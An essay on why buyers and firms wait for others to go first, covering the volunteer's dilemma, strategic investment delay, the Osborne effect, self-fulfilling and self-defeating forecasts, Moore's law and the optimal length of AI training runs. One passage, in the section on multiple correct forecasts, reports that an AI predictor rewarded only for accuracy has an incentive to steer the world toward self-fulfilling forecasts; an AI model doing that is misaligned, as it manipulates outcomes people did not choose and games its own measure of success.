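If early production makes a technology cheaper, as the wartime figures suggest it partly does, the first buyers pay for progress that later buyers enjoy, so each buyer would prefer that someone else go first. Economists use the term "free riding" for benefiting from such progress without contributing to it. Free riding can keep a technology that everyone wants from getting started.

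### One volunteer is enough

Suppose two firms could each build the first plant of a new kind. A firm that builds gets 6, whatever the other does. A firm that waits gets 10 if the other builds, because it can copy a working design, but only 2 if neither builds.

Each firm should build only if it expects the other to wait. If the firms are alike and can't talk to each other, neither knows what to expect. The game has one equilibrium (a pattern in which neither firm gains by changing course alone) where both behave the same way, and in it each builds with a probability of one half. Waiting then brings 10 half the time and 2 half the time, for an average of 6, the same as building. There is a one-in-four chance that neither firm builds.

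With n firms, waiting is worth 10 − 8q^(n−1), where q is the chance that any one firm waits. Setting this equal to 6 gives q^(n−1) = 1/2. The chance that all n firms wait is therefore q^n = q/2, which rises towards one half as n grows.

| Firms | Chance that a given firm builds | Chance that nobody builds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 29% | 35% |
| 10 | 7.4% | 46% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 49.7% |

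The problem is about twice as likely to go unsolved with a hundred firms as with two, although any one firm could solve it alone.

Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, named this kind of game and pointed out how low the expected payoff is in the mixed equilibrium. Each firm in the example expects 6, which it could have guaranteed itself by building, so the chance to free-ride doesn't raise any firm's expected payoff.

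Other equilibria are much better. If one firm builds and the other 99 wait, any firm that switched would do worse, and the average payoff is 9.96. The difficulty is choosing the builder, since every firm would rather wait. Diekmann concluded that the game has a definite rational answer only if the players can talk freely. Even without talking, it helps if everyone knows that most firms will never build. If 98 of the hundred are ruled out this way, the remaining two are back in the two-firm game, and the chance that nobody builds falls to a quarter.

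Real firms can also change their minds after a year in which nothing happens. Weesie (1994), in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, studied players who can see what the others have done and must decide how long to hold out. Suppose the firms in the example discount at 5 per cent a year and each gets 2 if nobody ever builds. Building is worth 4 more than that, so a year's delay costs a firm 0.2. A free ride is worth another 4, so holding out makes sense only if there is at least a 5 per cent chance each year that another firm builds. With two firms, each therefore builds at a rate of 5 per cent a year, and the first plant appears after ten years on average. With a hundred firms, the chances of the other 99 have to add up to 5 per cent, and the average wait is almost 20 years.

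People are often more willing to go first than this suggests. In *Let Me, or Let George?*, Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017) gave $10 to every member of a small group except one. The others had 30 seconds to decide whether to give up $1, or $4 in some sessions, so that the person left out would end up with as much as the volunteer. Only one volunteer was needed. Someone who cared only that the person got help would have waited until the last moment, but 22 per cent volunteered at the first possible instant when it cost $1, and 15 per cent when it cost $4. When the experimenters promised to announce who had paid, the figures rose to 36 and 19 per cent.

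If even 15 per cent of people behave like this, the chance that a group includes none of them falls from 72 per cent with two people to 20 per cent with ten, so a larger group is safer. Bergstrom and colleagues use this to explain Wikipedia and the operating system Linux, which depend on unpaid contributors, but relying on volunteers is a less promising way to fund a chemical plant.

### Watching the first investor

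In the volunteer's dilemma, everyone knows what the plant is worth. When firms don't know whether a project will be profitable, they have another reason to let somebody else start, because they can learn by watching.

Chamley and Gale (1994), in *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment*, imagined an economy in a slump where some firms find investments that will pay off only if conditions have improved. Finding one suggests that conditions have improved, because more firms find them when conditions are good. A firm can learn how many others have found one only by seeing how many invest. One firm's investment doesn't make another's more profitable, so it helps the other firms only by giving them information.

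For example, suppose an economy has a very large number of firms, and conditions are equally likely to be good or bad. An opportunity to invest reaches 60 per cent of firms in good conditions and 40 per cent in bad. Investing gains 50 if conditions are good and loses 50 if they are bad. A firm with an opportunity therefore puts the chance of good conditions at 60 per cent and expects to gain 10 by investing now. Each period of delay reduces any later gain by 10 per cent.

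If every other firm with an opportunity invested immediately, a firm that waited one period would learn whether conditions are good or bad, and waiting would be worth 27, so they won't all invest immediately. But if they all wait, nobody learns anything. In equilibrium, each firm invests with a tiny probability, just large enough to make waiting and investing equally attractive. On average, about 1.9 firms invest in the first period if conditions are good and 1.2 if they are bad, whether the economy has ten thousand firms or a million.

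If two firms invest, the others raise their estimate from 60 to about 65 per cent. If only one does, they lower it to 55 per cent but keep going. If none does, the estimate falls to 45 per cent, at which investing has an expected loss. Nobody then invests, so no new information appears and investment stops for good. Even in good conditions, there is a 16 per cent chance of this happening in the first period alone. If the estimate ever passes 91 per cent, waiting another period costs more than certainty would be worth, so every remaining firm invests.

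The stall therefore has no fixed length in the model. Chamley and Gale predict a period of negligible investment that ends in either a surge or a collapse, and this period is no shorter in a larger economy. The losses from delay also cancel out whatever firms gain from watching one another, so each firm still makes an average of 10, the same as if it had invested immediately. If firms are very patient, they hardly ever invest in a bad project, but they may still abandon a good one.

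Clear cases of this are hard to find. American steelmakers may have been watching one another before they adopted the basic oxygen furnace, but its slow spread afterwards doesn't look much like a surge.

Firms that can do their own research may also free ride on each other's. *Strategic investment evaluation* (Kirpalani and Madsen, 2023) models two firms that choose how fast to study a project in private and when to invest in public. As in the volunteer's dilemma, the firms do best jointly in an equilibrium where they behave differently.

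### Whether patient buyers slow innovation

Buyers who hold out for something better also give manufacturers a reason to make it. *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011) studies the market for PC processors, where Intel and its smaller rival AMD made 95 per cent of sales. Processors hardly wear out, so new ones have to compete with the ones people already own. In 2004, 82 per cent of PC purchases were replacements.

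Goettler and Gordon built a model in which buyers, expecting better chips and lower prices, decide every quarter whether to upgrade or wait, while Intel and AMD choose their prices and research spending. They fitted it to data on prices, quality, market shares and research from 1993 to 2004, then ran it again without AMD.

Without a competitor, Intel innovated 4.2 per cent faster, because it had to keep improving its chips to persuade people to replace their old ones. But prices were 50 per cent higher, which left buyers worse off by about $12 billion a year. If first-time buyers had arrived fast enough, Intel would have innovated more slowly without a competitor than with one, because it could have sold to them without outdoing its own earlier chips. Innovation also fell when Goettler and Gordon let chips wear out in their model, because owners needed less persuasion to replace them and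 had less reason to pay for quality that wouldn't last.

Goettler and Gordon tested patience more directly in an earlier version of the work, *Durable Goods Oligopoly with Innovation* (2008), and found that innovation increased with the weight buyers gave to the future. But buyers who care more about the future will also pay more for a long-lasting chip, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of waiting. The published article does not list this result among its findings.

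These results come from simulations of an established industry, where somebody is always buying. The model also takes progress by the makers of chip-manufacturing equipment as given, though those companies need customers too. The results make it doubtful that ordinary patience among buyers slows an established technology much, but they don't show what happens when a whole market stops buying.

### The Osborne story

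Osborne Computer, which made an early portable computer, is the standard example of a company ruined by waiting customers, but the story is probably wrong about Osborne. The Pavek Museum's *Too Much, Too Soon* still says that the company announced better models in 1983, sales of its existing one dropped, and the lack of cash bankrupted it. People call this the "Osborne effect".

In *The Rise and Fall of the Osborne Computer Corporation*, museum curator Fischer (2015) denies that the Osborne effect happened and blames the company's failure on manufacturing problems and a struggle between the founder, Adam Osborne, and his new chief executive. David Farquhar, in *Osborne Computer's bankruptcy and the Osborne effect*, reports that Osborne claimed in his memoir to have invented the story to explain to a *Wall Street Journal* reporter why the company had taken in no money for two months. Farquhar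 found no accounts from before the newspaper published the story in July 1983. The company had also lost $8 million, by its final reckoning, in the financial year that ended about two months before it announced the new model.

Osborne isn't an ideal source, and he concedes in his memoir that there were rumours of a new machine and that daily sales fell from 600 to under 200 that spring. Customers may have been waiting for the new machine, or they may have been buying the Kaypro, a cheaper rival with a bigger screen. Techdirt's *The Osborne Effect Is A Myth?* (2005) attributes the Kaypro explanation to the journalist Robert Cringely.

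A better example may be North Star, a computer company that in about 1978 announced a disk controller with twice the capacity of its existing one at the same price. Sales of the old controller stopped, and the company nearly went broke before it could supply the new one. John Dvorak, who co-wrote Osborne's memoir, recalls this in The Register's *No Osborne Effect at Osborne* (2005). Even if he remembers correctly, the customers were waiting for a product that North Star had already developed, so their waiting could hurt the company but was too late to stop the improvement.

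### What breaks the deadlock

The simplest solution is a buyer who gains enough to act alone. If one firm in the hundred-firm game got 11 from building, it would build regardless of what it expected the others to do. But it would build what it needed, which might not suit the firms that were waiting.

A government can instead pay firms to act. Offering 2 to every firm that builds cuts the chance that no firm builds from about 50 to 25 per cent, and costs the government about 2.8 on average. Paying one chosen firm slightly more than 4 guarantees that the plant is built, provided that firm can build it.

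A prize for one winner works less well than its size suggests. A prize of 4 would cover everything a firm gives up by building, but because each firm knows others may compete for it, there is still about a 24 per cent chance that nobody builds. The sponsor must also be able to describe the achievement in advance, and entrants must be able to pay for their work until somebody wins.

Subsidies can also help when firms lack information. In the slump example, after a period without investment, a firm expects to lose about 5 by investing, so a subsidy of 6 would get some firms investing again. But if conditions really are bad, the government will have subsidized investments that fail.

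The bill can be much larger for a technology that gets cheaper as more of it is produced. In the earlier example, a machine's price stays at 2,000 because every buyer is waiting for it to fall to 500. If a thousand machines exist, a government that pays the difference will spend 1,500 on the next machine and about 15 million in total before the price reaches 500. If the price would have fallen with time anyway, most of that money is wasted.

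The buyers could also solve this problem themselves with an advance purchase commitment, a promise to buy a product before anyone makes it. The price will fall to 500 after about 73,000 more machines are made, at an average cost of about 707. Each machine is worth 2,000 to its buyer, so if 73,000 buyers signed up at 707, all of them would gain. But any one of them would do better to stay out and pay 500 later, so the free riding returns unless the contract takes effect only when enough people sign. The buyers also have to specify the machine before anyone knows what will be possible, and could end up committed to an outdated one.

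A patent makes free riders pay. If the 99 firms that copied the first plant each paid its builder 0.05, the builder would end up with almost 11 and the others with 9.95, so firms would want to go first. But patents cover inventions, and anyone can observe much of what a pioneer reveals, such as whether customers exist, without paying. Protection can also be too strong. Goettler and Gordon simulated two equally capable chipmakers and made it harder for whichever fell behind to catch up by using the leader's advances. Innovation rose at first, but once catching up became hard enough, the weaker firm gave up and the leader put less effort into innovation. When the weaker firm couldn't use the leader's advances at all, innovation was 13 per cent lower than when it could use them to the extent estimated for Intel and AMD.

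Thijssen, Huisman and Kort (2003), in *The Effects of Information on Strategic Investment and Welfare*, modelled two firms considering a risky project, where the first to invest wins a larger market share and the second learns from the first. The firms either race to invest first or each hold out for the other to go first. According to *Real Options and Preemption under Incomplete Information*, fear of being beaten can bring investment forward to any point between the date a monopolist would choose and the date the project breaks even. In the Everglades canal example, a firm that feared a rival might build as soon as the canal was worth its cost, instead of waiting until it was worth twice that.

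Firms race to innovate only if winning is profitable, and close competition can remove that profit. Goettler and Gordon simulated a market in which a second Intel replaced AMD. The price war left both firms with less to gain from a better chip, and the best chip on the market improved about 20 per cent more slowly than under a monopoly.

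## How forecasts change the trends they describe

Firms that are waiting for one another have to guess what the others will do, and a published forecast gives them all the same guess. In the hundred-firm game, if a trusted analyst announces that somebody will certainly build the first plant, every firm waits and nobody builds it. If the analyst announces instead that nobody will build, every firm gains by building, so that forecast is wrong too.

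A forecast is reflexive if publishing it changes the outcome. A self-defeating forecast prevents what it predicts. Merton (1948) named the opposite kind in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*. In his example, a rumour spreads in 1932 that a sound bank is insolvent. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals make the bank insolvent. Whoever started the rumour can then cite the failure as proof that they were right all along. Merton contrasted this with astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet has no effect on its orbit.

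Forecasts of technological progress rarely start out false in Merton's sense, but their accuracy can still depend on who believes them.

### Allowing for the reaction

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that no one could ever forecast the economy from economic theory and statistics alone, because any forecast with enough authority would change what people did. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the subject, begins with his argument. If a forecaster corrects a forecast for people's reaction, people will react to the corrected forecast, which will then need correcting too, seemingly without end.

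A forecast can change a trend and still come true if the forecaster allows for people's reaction to it. Suppose computing power per dollar would grow by 50 per cent without a forecast, but buyers respond to a forecast of rapid growth by postponing their purchases, and the lost sales reduce growth by half the forecast figure. If the forecaster publishes 50 per cent, growth will be only 25 per cent. The only forecast that would come true is 33⅓ per cent, because the reaction would reduce growth by 16⅔ percentage points, from 50 to 33⅓ per cent.

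The wrong forecast also misleads the buyers who trust it. At the forecast rate of 50 per cent a year, delay would help with any job that would take more than about two and a half years. At the actual rate of 25 per cent, it helps only with jobs longer than about four and a half years. A group with a three-year job that trusted the forecast would wait almost six months and finish two months later than if it had started at once.

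People may also respond to a forecast by investing. Suppose chipmakers and their backers treat a forecast of rapid growth as a sign of a large future market, and invest enough that actual growth is 10 per cent plus three quarters of the forecast. The correct forecast is then 40 per cent. A cautious forecaster who publishes 20 per cent will see growth of 25 per cent, and may conclude that the forecast was only slightly too low.

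Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, proved that a correct public forecast exists under fairly general conditions, and Herbert Simon did the same for election polls that year. The proof is short for a single quantity, such as a growth rate that always lies between 0 and 100 per cent. Growth can't turn out lower than a published forecast of 0 or higher than a published forecast of 100. If growth changes without jumps as the forecast moves from 0 to 100, some forecast in that range must equal the growth that follows it.

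The proof doesn't show how to find that point. An obvious method is to publish last year's growth as this year's forecast. The table shows the results of this method for the two examples and for a third, in which buyers react so strongly that growth is 80 per cent minus one and a half times the forecast.

| Forecast published | Buyers wait | Suppliers invest | Buyers react strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
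| Year 1 | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Year 2 | 25% | 25% | 35% |
| Year 3 | 37.5% | 28.8% | 27.5% |
| Year 4 | 31.3% | 31.6% | 38.8% |
| Year 5 | 34.4% | 33.7% | 21.9% |
| Year 6 | 32.8% | 35.3% | 47.2% |
| Correct forecast | 33.3% | 40% | 32% |

In the first column, each error is half the size of the one before and in the opposite direction, so the forecasts soon settle. In the second, each error is three quarters the size of the last, and the forecaster needs eleven corrections to get within one percentage point. In the third, the errors grow by half each year, although the first forecast was only two points out. The method works when a one-point change in the forecast moves growth by less than one point. When buyers react more strongly, the forecaster can still reach 32 by correcting less, for example by moving the forecast only halfway towards each new result.

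In *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), Grunberg and Modigliani defended their theorem against the philosopher Roger Buck, who had confused these two questions. Buck thought they were describing a forecaster who catches up with the public after a series of failures. They had proved only that a correct forecast exists, which is also true in the third column, where the forecaster never catches up.

To publish the correct figure at the first attempt, a forecaster has to know how people will react to it. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that this includes how far they will believe the forecast. If only half of the buyers in the first example paid attention, the correct forecast would be 40 per cent instead of 33. If the forecaster published 33, expecting everyone to listen, growth would be about 42 per cent.

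### Several correct forecasts, or none

Palacio-Vera calls people "hermits" if they do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers" if they do the same. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam and the firms in the volunteer's dilemma are hermits, while depositors in a bank run are trackers. When everyone is a tracker, more than one forecast can come true, and the forecaster's main problem is getting people to believe any of them.

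Suppose investors ignore a new technology when its forecast growth is below 20 per cent, and it then grows by 10 per cent. When the forecast is above 30 per cent, they all invest and it grows by 40 per cent. Between those forecasts, growth rises by three percentage points for each point of the forecast. Forecasts of 10, 25 and 40 per cent would all come true, but the middle one is unstable. If the forecaster starts at 24 per cent and then uses each year's growth as the next forecast, the forecasts fall to 22, 16 and finally 10. If the forecaster starts at 26 per cent, they rise to 28, 34 and finally 40.

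A forecaster who publishes 40 in this situation has partly chosen the outcome, and a perfect record won't show that 10 was also possible. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to predict well, learning how the world works and steering it to where it is easier to predict. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes steering as a danger with AI systems trained to make predictions. A system rewarded only for accuracy has an incentive to make self-fulfilling forecasts, especially of outcomes that little else could disrupt, whether or not anyone wants those outcomes.

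There may be no correct forecast. Suppose a government buys chips in bulk whenever the forecast for growth is below 30 per cent, which raises growth to 40. Otherwise it buys none, and growth is 20. A forecaster who keeps publishing last year's figure will alternate between 40 and 20. The theorem doesn't apply because growth jumps when the forecast crosses 30. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites Henshel's objection that people's reactions are rarely continuous, so the theorem seldom applies. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even for an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses a very narrow range of data.

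Machine learning researchers took up the problem because people act on models' predictions, which changes the data that the models later learn from. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes a bank whose model rates a loan applicant as risky. The bank therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Banks and other users commonly deal with such shifts by retraining the model on the latest data, much as the forecaster in the table publishes last year's growth.

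Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data it has helped to produce gives the same model back. They proved that repeated retraining approaches a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the most that outcomes can shift for each unit of change in the model, while γ and β describe the shape of the error measure that training minimises. When the model is a single number and the measure is squared error, γ and β are both 2, so outcomes must move by less than one point for each point of the forecast. The same condition separates the first two columns of the table from the third.

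When people react more strongly than this, a forecaster predicting a single growth rate can still find a correct figure by searching between 0 and 100, as long as they know how people will react and the reaction has no jumps. With many connected predictions, the search can be practically impossible. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved that just past the threshold, finding a stable model is as hard as finding an equilibrium in a general game, for which there is probably no efficient method.

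Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid the difficulty by letting the forecaster choose at random among several models. In the government example, the forecaster could publish 30 per cent half the time and 29.9 per cent the rest of the time. Growth would then average 30 per cent, and no single figure would have fitted the resulting record noticeably better than this mixture. They prove that many standard learning methods lead to a stable mixture of this kind, however people respond to the forecasts.

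This is a limited success because every forecast in the mixture is still off by about ten points. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) argues more generally that forecasts can match outcomes on average and still be nearly useless. Suppose the share of suppliers who commit to a new chip equals the forecast chance that it arrives on time, and the actual chance equals that share. A forecast of 50 per cent would be accurate but no help in planning, even though a forecast of 100 per cent would be just as accurate and would ensure that the chip arrived on time.

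### Moore's law as a timetable

Moore's law gave chipmakers and their suppliers a shared schedule. A new generation of chips needs finer printing machines, purer materials and better testing equipment, which different companies make. A supplier who is ready two years early has nobody to sell to, and one who is two years late may hold up everyone else, so they all gain from working to the same date.

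Gordon Moore later described his law as more or less self-fulfilling, because every company in the industry knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep to the curve. In the 1990s American chipmakers began publishing shared roadmaps, which became international later in the decade. For each generation of chips, the roadmap gave a date and listed what manufacturers would need by then, including things nobody yet knew how to make. An equipment maker could use it to decide when to have a machine ready, and a research group could see which problems would soon hold up progress.

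The 1994 edition of the semiconductor roadmap forecast chips with 180-nanometre features for 2001, and the 1997 edition moved the date up to 1999. If every company knows the date its rivals are aiming for, each has a reason to aim for an earlier one. The timetable would then be partly self-defeating, because publishing it would make progress faster than it predicted.

Self-fulfilment cannot explain the whole trend, however. Carmakers would also profit from doubling performance every two years, but no forecast could have produced a car that travels 1,600 miles on a gallon of petrol. Chips contain enormous numbers of nearly identical parts, and cutting the length and width of each part by 30 per cent fits twice as many into the same area. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM showed how to shrink transistors without increasing the heat per square millimetre, so smaller parts could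 also run faster. Processor speeds stopped rising around 2004 because this method no longer worked, although customers wanted faster chips as much as ever.

The timing also counts against a purely self-fulfilling explanation. In data that Jonathan Koomey gathered on computers built from 1946 to 2009, computations per kilowatt-hour doubled about every 1.6 years. The data begin nearly twenty years before Moore published his forecast in 1965, so the forecast can't have caused the early gains.

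Most plausibly, physics allowed a range of rates and the forecast helped companies settle on one. A forecast of doubling every six months would probably have failed whatever companies believed. Within the possible range, the shared date mattered because keeping the pace required ever more research, and a company is more willing to spend on its part of a new generation if it expects the other parts to be ready by then.

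Customers who wait can rely less on Moore's law than on a purely physical trend, because suppliers keep to the timetable only if they expect customers to buy. This danger may not be visible in the growth figures. If, for each point of forecast growth, waiting customers slowed actual growth by half a point and eager suppliers raised it by half a point, the two effects would cancel and the forecast would appear to make no difference.

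### Forecasts about AI

People often claim that forecasts of powerful AI are bringing it closer, or are frightening people into preventing a disaster. *Save 2050* (2026), a proposal for a worldwide forecasting platform on the future of AI, warns of both effects. The platform's gloomy forecasts might cause panic, a rush to grab resources, or resignation, a modern form of the Idle Argument in which people decide that effort is pointless because failure is fated. They might also lead people to change course, so that the forecasts turn out wrong and the public stops trusting the platform. These concerns are reasonable, but the proposal offers no evidence of how large either effect would be.

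In 2025 a former student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who had left her course and gone to work for an AI safety organisation, told *Forbes* she had worried that AI might kill her before she could graduate. Her account is good evidence that a belief about the future changed one career, but it doesn't show how many others have done the same or which forecast persuaded her. If enough people reacted as she did and their work succeeded, the forecast would turn out wrong partly because people had believed it.

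The evidence on investment is less direct. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays arguing that human-level AI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. He then started an investment fund of the same name, which managed more than $1.5 billion by the summer of 2025, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. His investors evidently backed his view of the future, but much of their money might have gone into AI companies anyway. Also, when a fund buys existing shares, the money goes to the sellers rather than directly into new data centres.

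In policy, the best-known case is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, which describes AI systems taking over AI research within a few years. The following month, the American vice-president, JD Vance, told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. This shows that the forecast reached someone powerful, but not that it changed any decision he or the government made.

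Stronger evidence will be hard to get because people see forecasts at the same time as everything the forecasts are based on. An investor who reads that AI will improve rapidly has probably also seen the latest models and their makers' revenue. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) describes the same difficulty in elections, where donors and journalists respond to polls and debates as well as prediction markets. To isolate the effect of the market's price, a researcher would need an event that moved the price without changing the candidates' real prospects, or a statistical method that the field does not yet have.

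*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats the effect of forecasts on outcomes as a causal question, and its model allows forecasts to be partly random. The randomness helps separate the effect of a forecast from the effect of the evidence behind it. Suppose a respected forecaster corrects an arithmetic mistake and moves the expected date of human-level AI by three years, in a week with no other news. If companies then changed their building plans, the new forecast would probably be the cause.

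### What a forecast takes for granted

Anyone using a forecast to decide whether to wait needs to know whether it already accounts for other people waiting. Suppose a forecaster predicts that computing power per dollar will grow by 33 per cent a year, having allowed for the buyers who will wait. A buyer can then use 33 per cent in the wait calculation and postpone any job that would take longer than about three and a half years. Lowering the figure because others will be waiting would count their reaction twice. But if the forecaster simply extended a trend from years when hardly anyone waited, the figure will be too high once many people act on it.

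The same figure is the wrong starting point for someone who can influence all the buyers at once, such as an industry adviser. In the waiting example, growth is 33 per cent because buyers hold back. If the adviser persuaded them all to keep buying, growth would be 50 per cent. The adviser therefore has to compare the growth that would follow from each piece of advice instead of planning around a single forecast.

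*Save 2050* recommends wording forecasts as conditionals, which would help both buyers and advisers. For example, a forecaster might predict growth of 50 per cent if buyers carry on as before, and 25 per cent if they postpone purchases as much as they would if they expected 50 per cent. Buyers then have to judge which condition is more likely, while advisers can see how much could be gained by changing what buyers do.

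People can make the same mistake when they look back at a prediction that failed because somebody acted on it. Farina and Perdomo describe public schools in Wisconsin, where a model estimates each student's chance of graduating and those below a cutoff qualify for extra help. Students just below the cutoff are more likely to graduate than those just above it. An administrator who saw only the results might conclude that the predictions for the students who got help were too low and that they didn't need it. If the school then withdrew the help, fewer of them would graduate.

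## Putting off work that better AI could do

Training a large AI model takes weeks or months of computing on expensive chips, so its developer has the same reason to wait as the group with the ten-year simulation. A training run that starts later can use faster chips and better methods, and may overtake one that has already been running for a year.

### How long to train a model

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, consider a developer who has a fixed budget and a fixed deadline and wants to do as much computing as possible in the time. A longer run has to start earlier, on chips that give less computing for the money. If the run lasts L years and the computing power that a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g, the total amount of computing is proportional to

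L·e^(−gL)

The derivative is (1 − gL)·e^(−gL), which equals zero when L = 1/g. The best run therefore lasts one growth time, as it does when the aim is to finish early, whatever the budget or deadline. A developer with ten years to go should still wait before starting the run.

Sevilla and colleagues estimate that computing per dollar doubles every 2.46 years, which makes the best length for a training run about 3.6 years. According to an earlier estimate they used, better training methods had also cut the computing needed for a given result 44-fold in seven years. Budgets were growing even faster, by a factor of about 2.8 a year. Each kind of growth is another reason to start later, so the rates add up and the best run gets shorter.

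| What grows | Developer adds new chips during the run | Best length of run |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | No | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and software | No | 1.2 years |
| Hardware and budget | No | 9.1 months |
| Hardware, software and budget | No | 6.5 months |
| Hardware and budget | Yes | 3.6 years |
| Hardware, software and budget | Yes | 10.2 months |

The last two rows drop the assumption of full lock-in. A developer who can add chips as money comes in doesn't need to delay the start to get a bigger budget, because next year's money can still go into a run started this year. With hardware and budget alone, the limit therefore returns to 3.6 years.

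Training methods are harder to change partway through a run, since the developer more or less settles on them at the start. Chips added later have to use the same old methods, and the faster the budget grows, the more computing goes into them. That is why the limit in the last case, where the budget grows, is 10.2 months, shorter than the 1.2 years for hardware and software with a fixed budget. Epoch AI added this case in May 2026, but the article's summary still gives the older limit of 14 to 15 months.

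By the formula, a developer whose run is half the best length still gets 82 per cent as much from each dollar as with the best length, and one whose run is twice the best length gets 74 per cent.

The fixed deadline looks like the weakest assumption, because a developer can usually release a model a month late. Sevilla and colleagues reply that many companies start runs at different times. In any quarter, the model trained with the most computing power will come from the company whose run was closest to the best length, even if nobody there calculated that length, and longer runs will be outclassed. This is a good argument that the length of leading runs is limited, but it assumes that the companies have similar budgets. A company with three times its rivals' money could lead with a badly timed run.

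Sevilla and colleagues expect real training runs to be shorter than their figures, because uncertainty about progress gives developers a reason not to commit money to one long project, and because hardware failures interrupt long runs. Renting can shorten runs even more. A developer who needs only a small part of a cloud company's chips can wait until just before the deadline, then rent many at once and train very briefly.

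Emberson and Edelman (2025), in *Frontier training runs will likely stop getting longer by around 2027*, updated the case that combines hardware and software progress. They put hardware progress at a factor of 1.35 a year and software progress at a factor of 3, which limits a run to 8.6 months, with a 90 per cent range from 6.1 to 14.2. They left out growing budgets, arguing that developers can add chips during a run. The case Epoch AI added a year later suggests this was a mistake, because growing budgets still shorten the best run if the training recipe is fixed. With the newer hardware and software rates and the budget growth from the 2022 article, the 2026 formula gives about 6.6 months.

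Actual training runs grew longer by a factor of about 1.4 a year in Epoch AI's data on 38 leading language models released since 2020. On that trend, they would reach 8.6 months in May 2027, with a 90 per cent range of August 2025 to September 2029. The same trend implies runs of about seven months in October 2026, slightly over the limit of 6.6 months. The seven-month figure is an extrapolation, and it would be unreliable if developers had already stopped lengthening their runs.

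The limit on the length of training runs matters for forecasting AI, because longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018. Once runs stop getting longer, developers can maintain that growth rate only by adding chips faster.

### Whether developers do the calculation

*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* tested the model on real training runs. It came out of a 2023 programme in which Epoch AI staff mentored Harvard students. It started with 746 runs, but most records did not say how long the run took, and only 95 had enough information for most of the tests.

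The longest run in the data took place in 2019 and lasted six months. That exceeded only the shortest limit, which newer figures for software progress had by then reduced to 5.4 months.

The data gave much less support to the idea that developers choose a run's length by weighing longer training against waiting for better hardware. The average run used a chip that had been on the market for two and a half years, and got about half as much computing per dollar as the best available chip. If developers faced the trade-off in the model, longer runs should have used worse chips than shorter runs from the same year. They didn't, except in 2016, when the data included only four runs. Longer runs also got far more computing per dollar, even among runs of over 100 hours, so most developers could have gained by training for longer.

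This last result is weaker than it looks because the test, like the model, counted the full purchase price of the chips as a cost of each run. A company that trains for a month can use the chips for something else afterwards, so a short run wastes much less money than the test implies. This is also a problem for the model, because if chips keep most of their value after a run, buying them shortly before the deadline costs little and the best run is shorter than 1/g.

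Chips also improve in steps, with a new generation every year or two, so a developer planning a three-month training run can seldom get a better chip by starting a few weeks later. Members of EleutherAI, which builds open AI models, said these jumps were too hard to forecast to plan around. They also said that OpenAI had changed hardware partway through training GPT-4, which made the run longer, but this claim is second-hand.

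The study concluded with more than 95 per cent confidence that the model does not describe how developers have chosen the length of their runs, though it found the limits plausible. In a reply to the study, someone from Epoch AI defended the model as an upper limit but agreed that other things usually decide the length. Developers mostly compare the improvement they see during training with the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. The reply gave 90 days as typical of recent large runs, such as the one for Meta's Llama 3. If the limit is 8.6 months, a 90-day run gets about two thirds as much from each dollar as the best run would, and the developer has a product to sell almost six months sooner.

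So the limit may still stop runs from growing much beyond a year, but it is poor evidence that AI companies wait for better tools. Denain and Wu (2026) point out in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that before a run, companies use large amounts of computing on experiments, on generating data and on models they never release. Some of those experiments produce the better methods that make a later start worthwhile, so a company that stopped everything to wait would lose part of the progress it was waiting for.

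### Research, software and novels

In January 2024, Ethan Mollick's *The Lazy Tyranny of the Wait Calculation* applied the wait calculation to projects that a better AI model could help with. Mollick had spent almost a decade building teaching games at the Wharton business school. He and the designer Justin Gary had made a board game that led teams through coming up with ideas. GPT-4 turned out to be better at this than most people, so he dropped his plan for an improved version of the game and wrote a prompt that produced a few dozen ideas in two minutes. He had also helped develop elaborate software for building business simulations, but a prompt could now do much of the same work, and he thought in hindsight that his teams could have waited.

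Mollick suggested that anyone planning a novel, a piece of software or an academic paper should ask how long it will realistically take and how much better AI could be by then. He recommended comparing the time better AI would save with the time spent waiting for it. He also suggested asking whether AI will soon do the whole job or change its purpose, and noted that people still play chess although computers play it better. He gave no numbers and said that nobody knew how good AI would get or how fast.

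Mollick was also wary of his own advice. Someone who waits doesn't learn from doing the work, and he said he could never have got an AI to build a teaching game if he hadn't spent years building them himself. This undercuts his claim that he could have waited, because the earlier work was part of why the later work was so quick. He also warned of an incentive trap, using the term more broadly than Kennedy did. A person who puts off everything in the hope that AI will do it someday may miss the pleasure of doing it, and the forecast might be wrong.

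At the start of 2025, an AI safety researcher gave colleagues firmer advice. The researcher said that tools for writing code were improving much faster than tools for having ideas, so colleagues should plan projects that were mostly engineering but not build them until an AI agent could. The researcher also resolved not to begin any large project without a clear reason to do it then, and suggested assuming that total coding time would halve every year.

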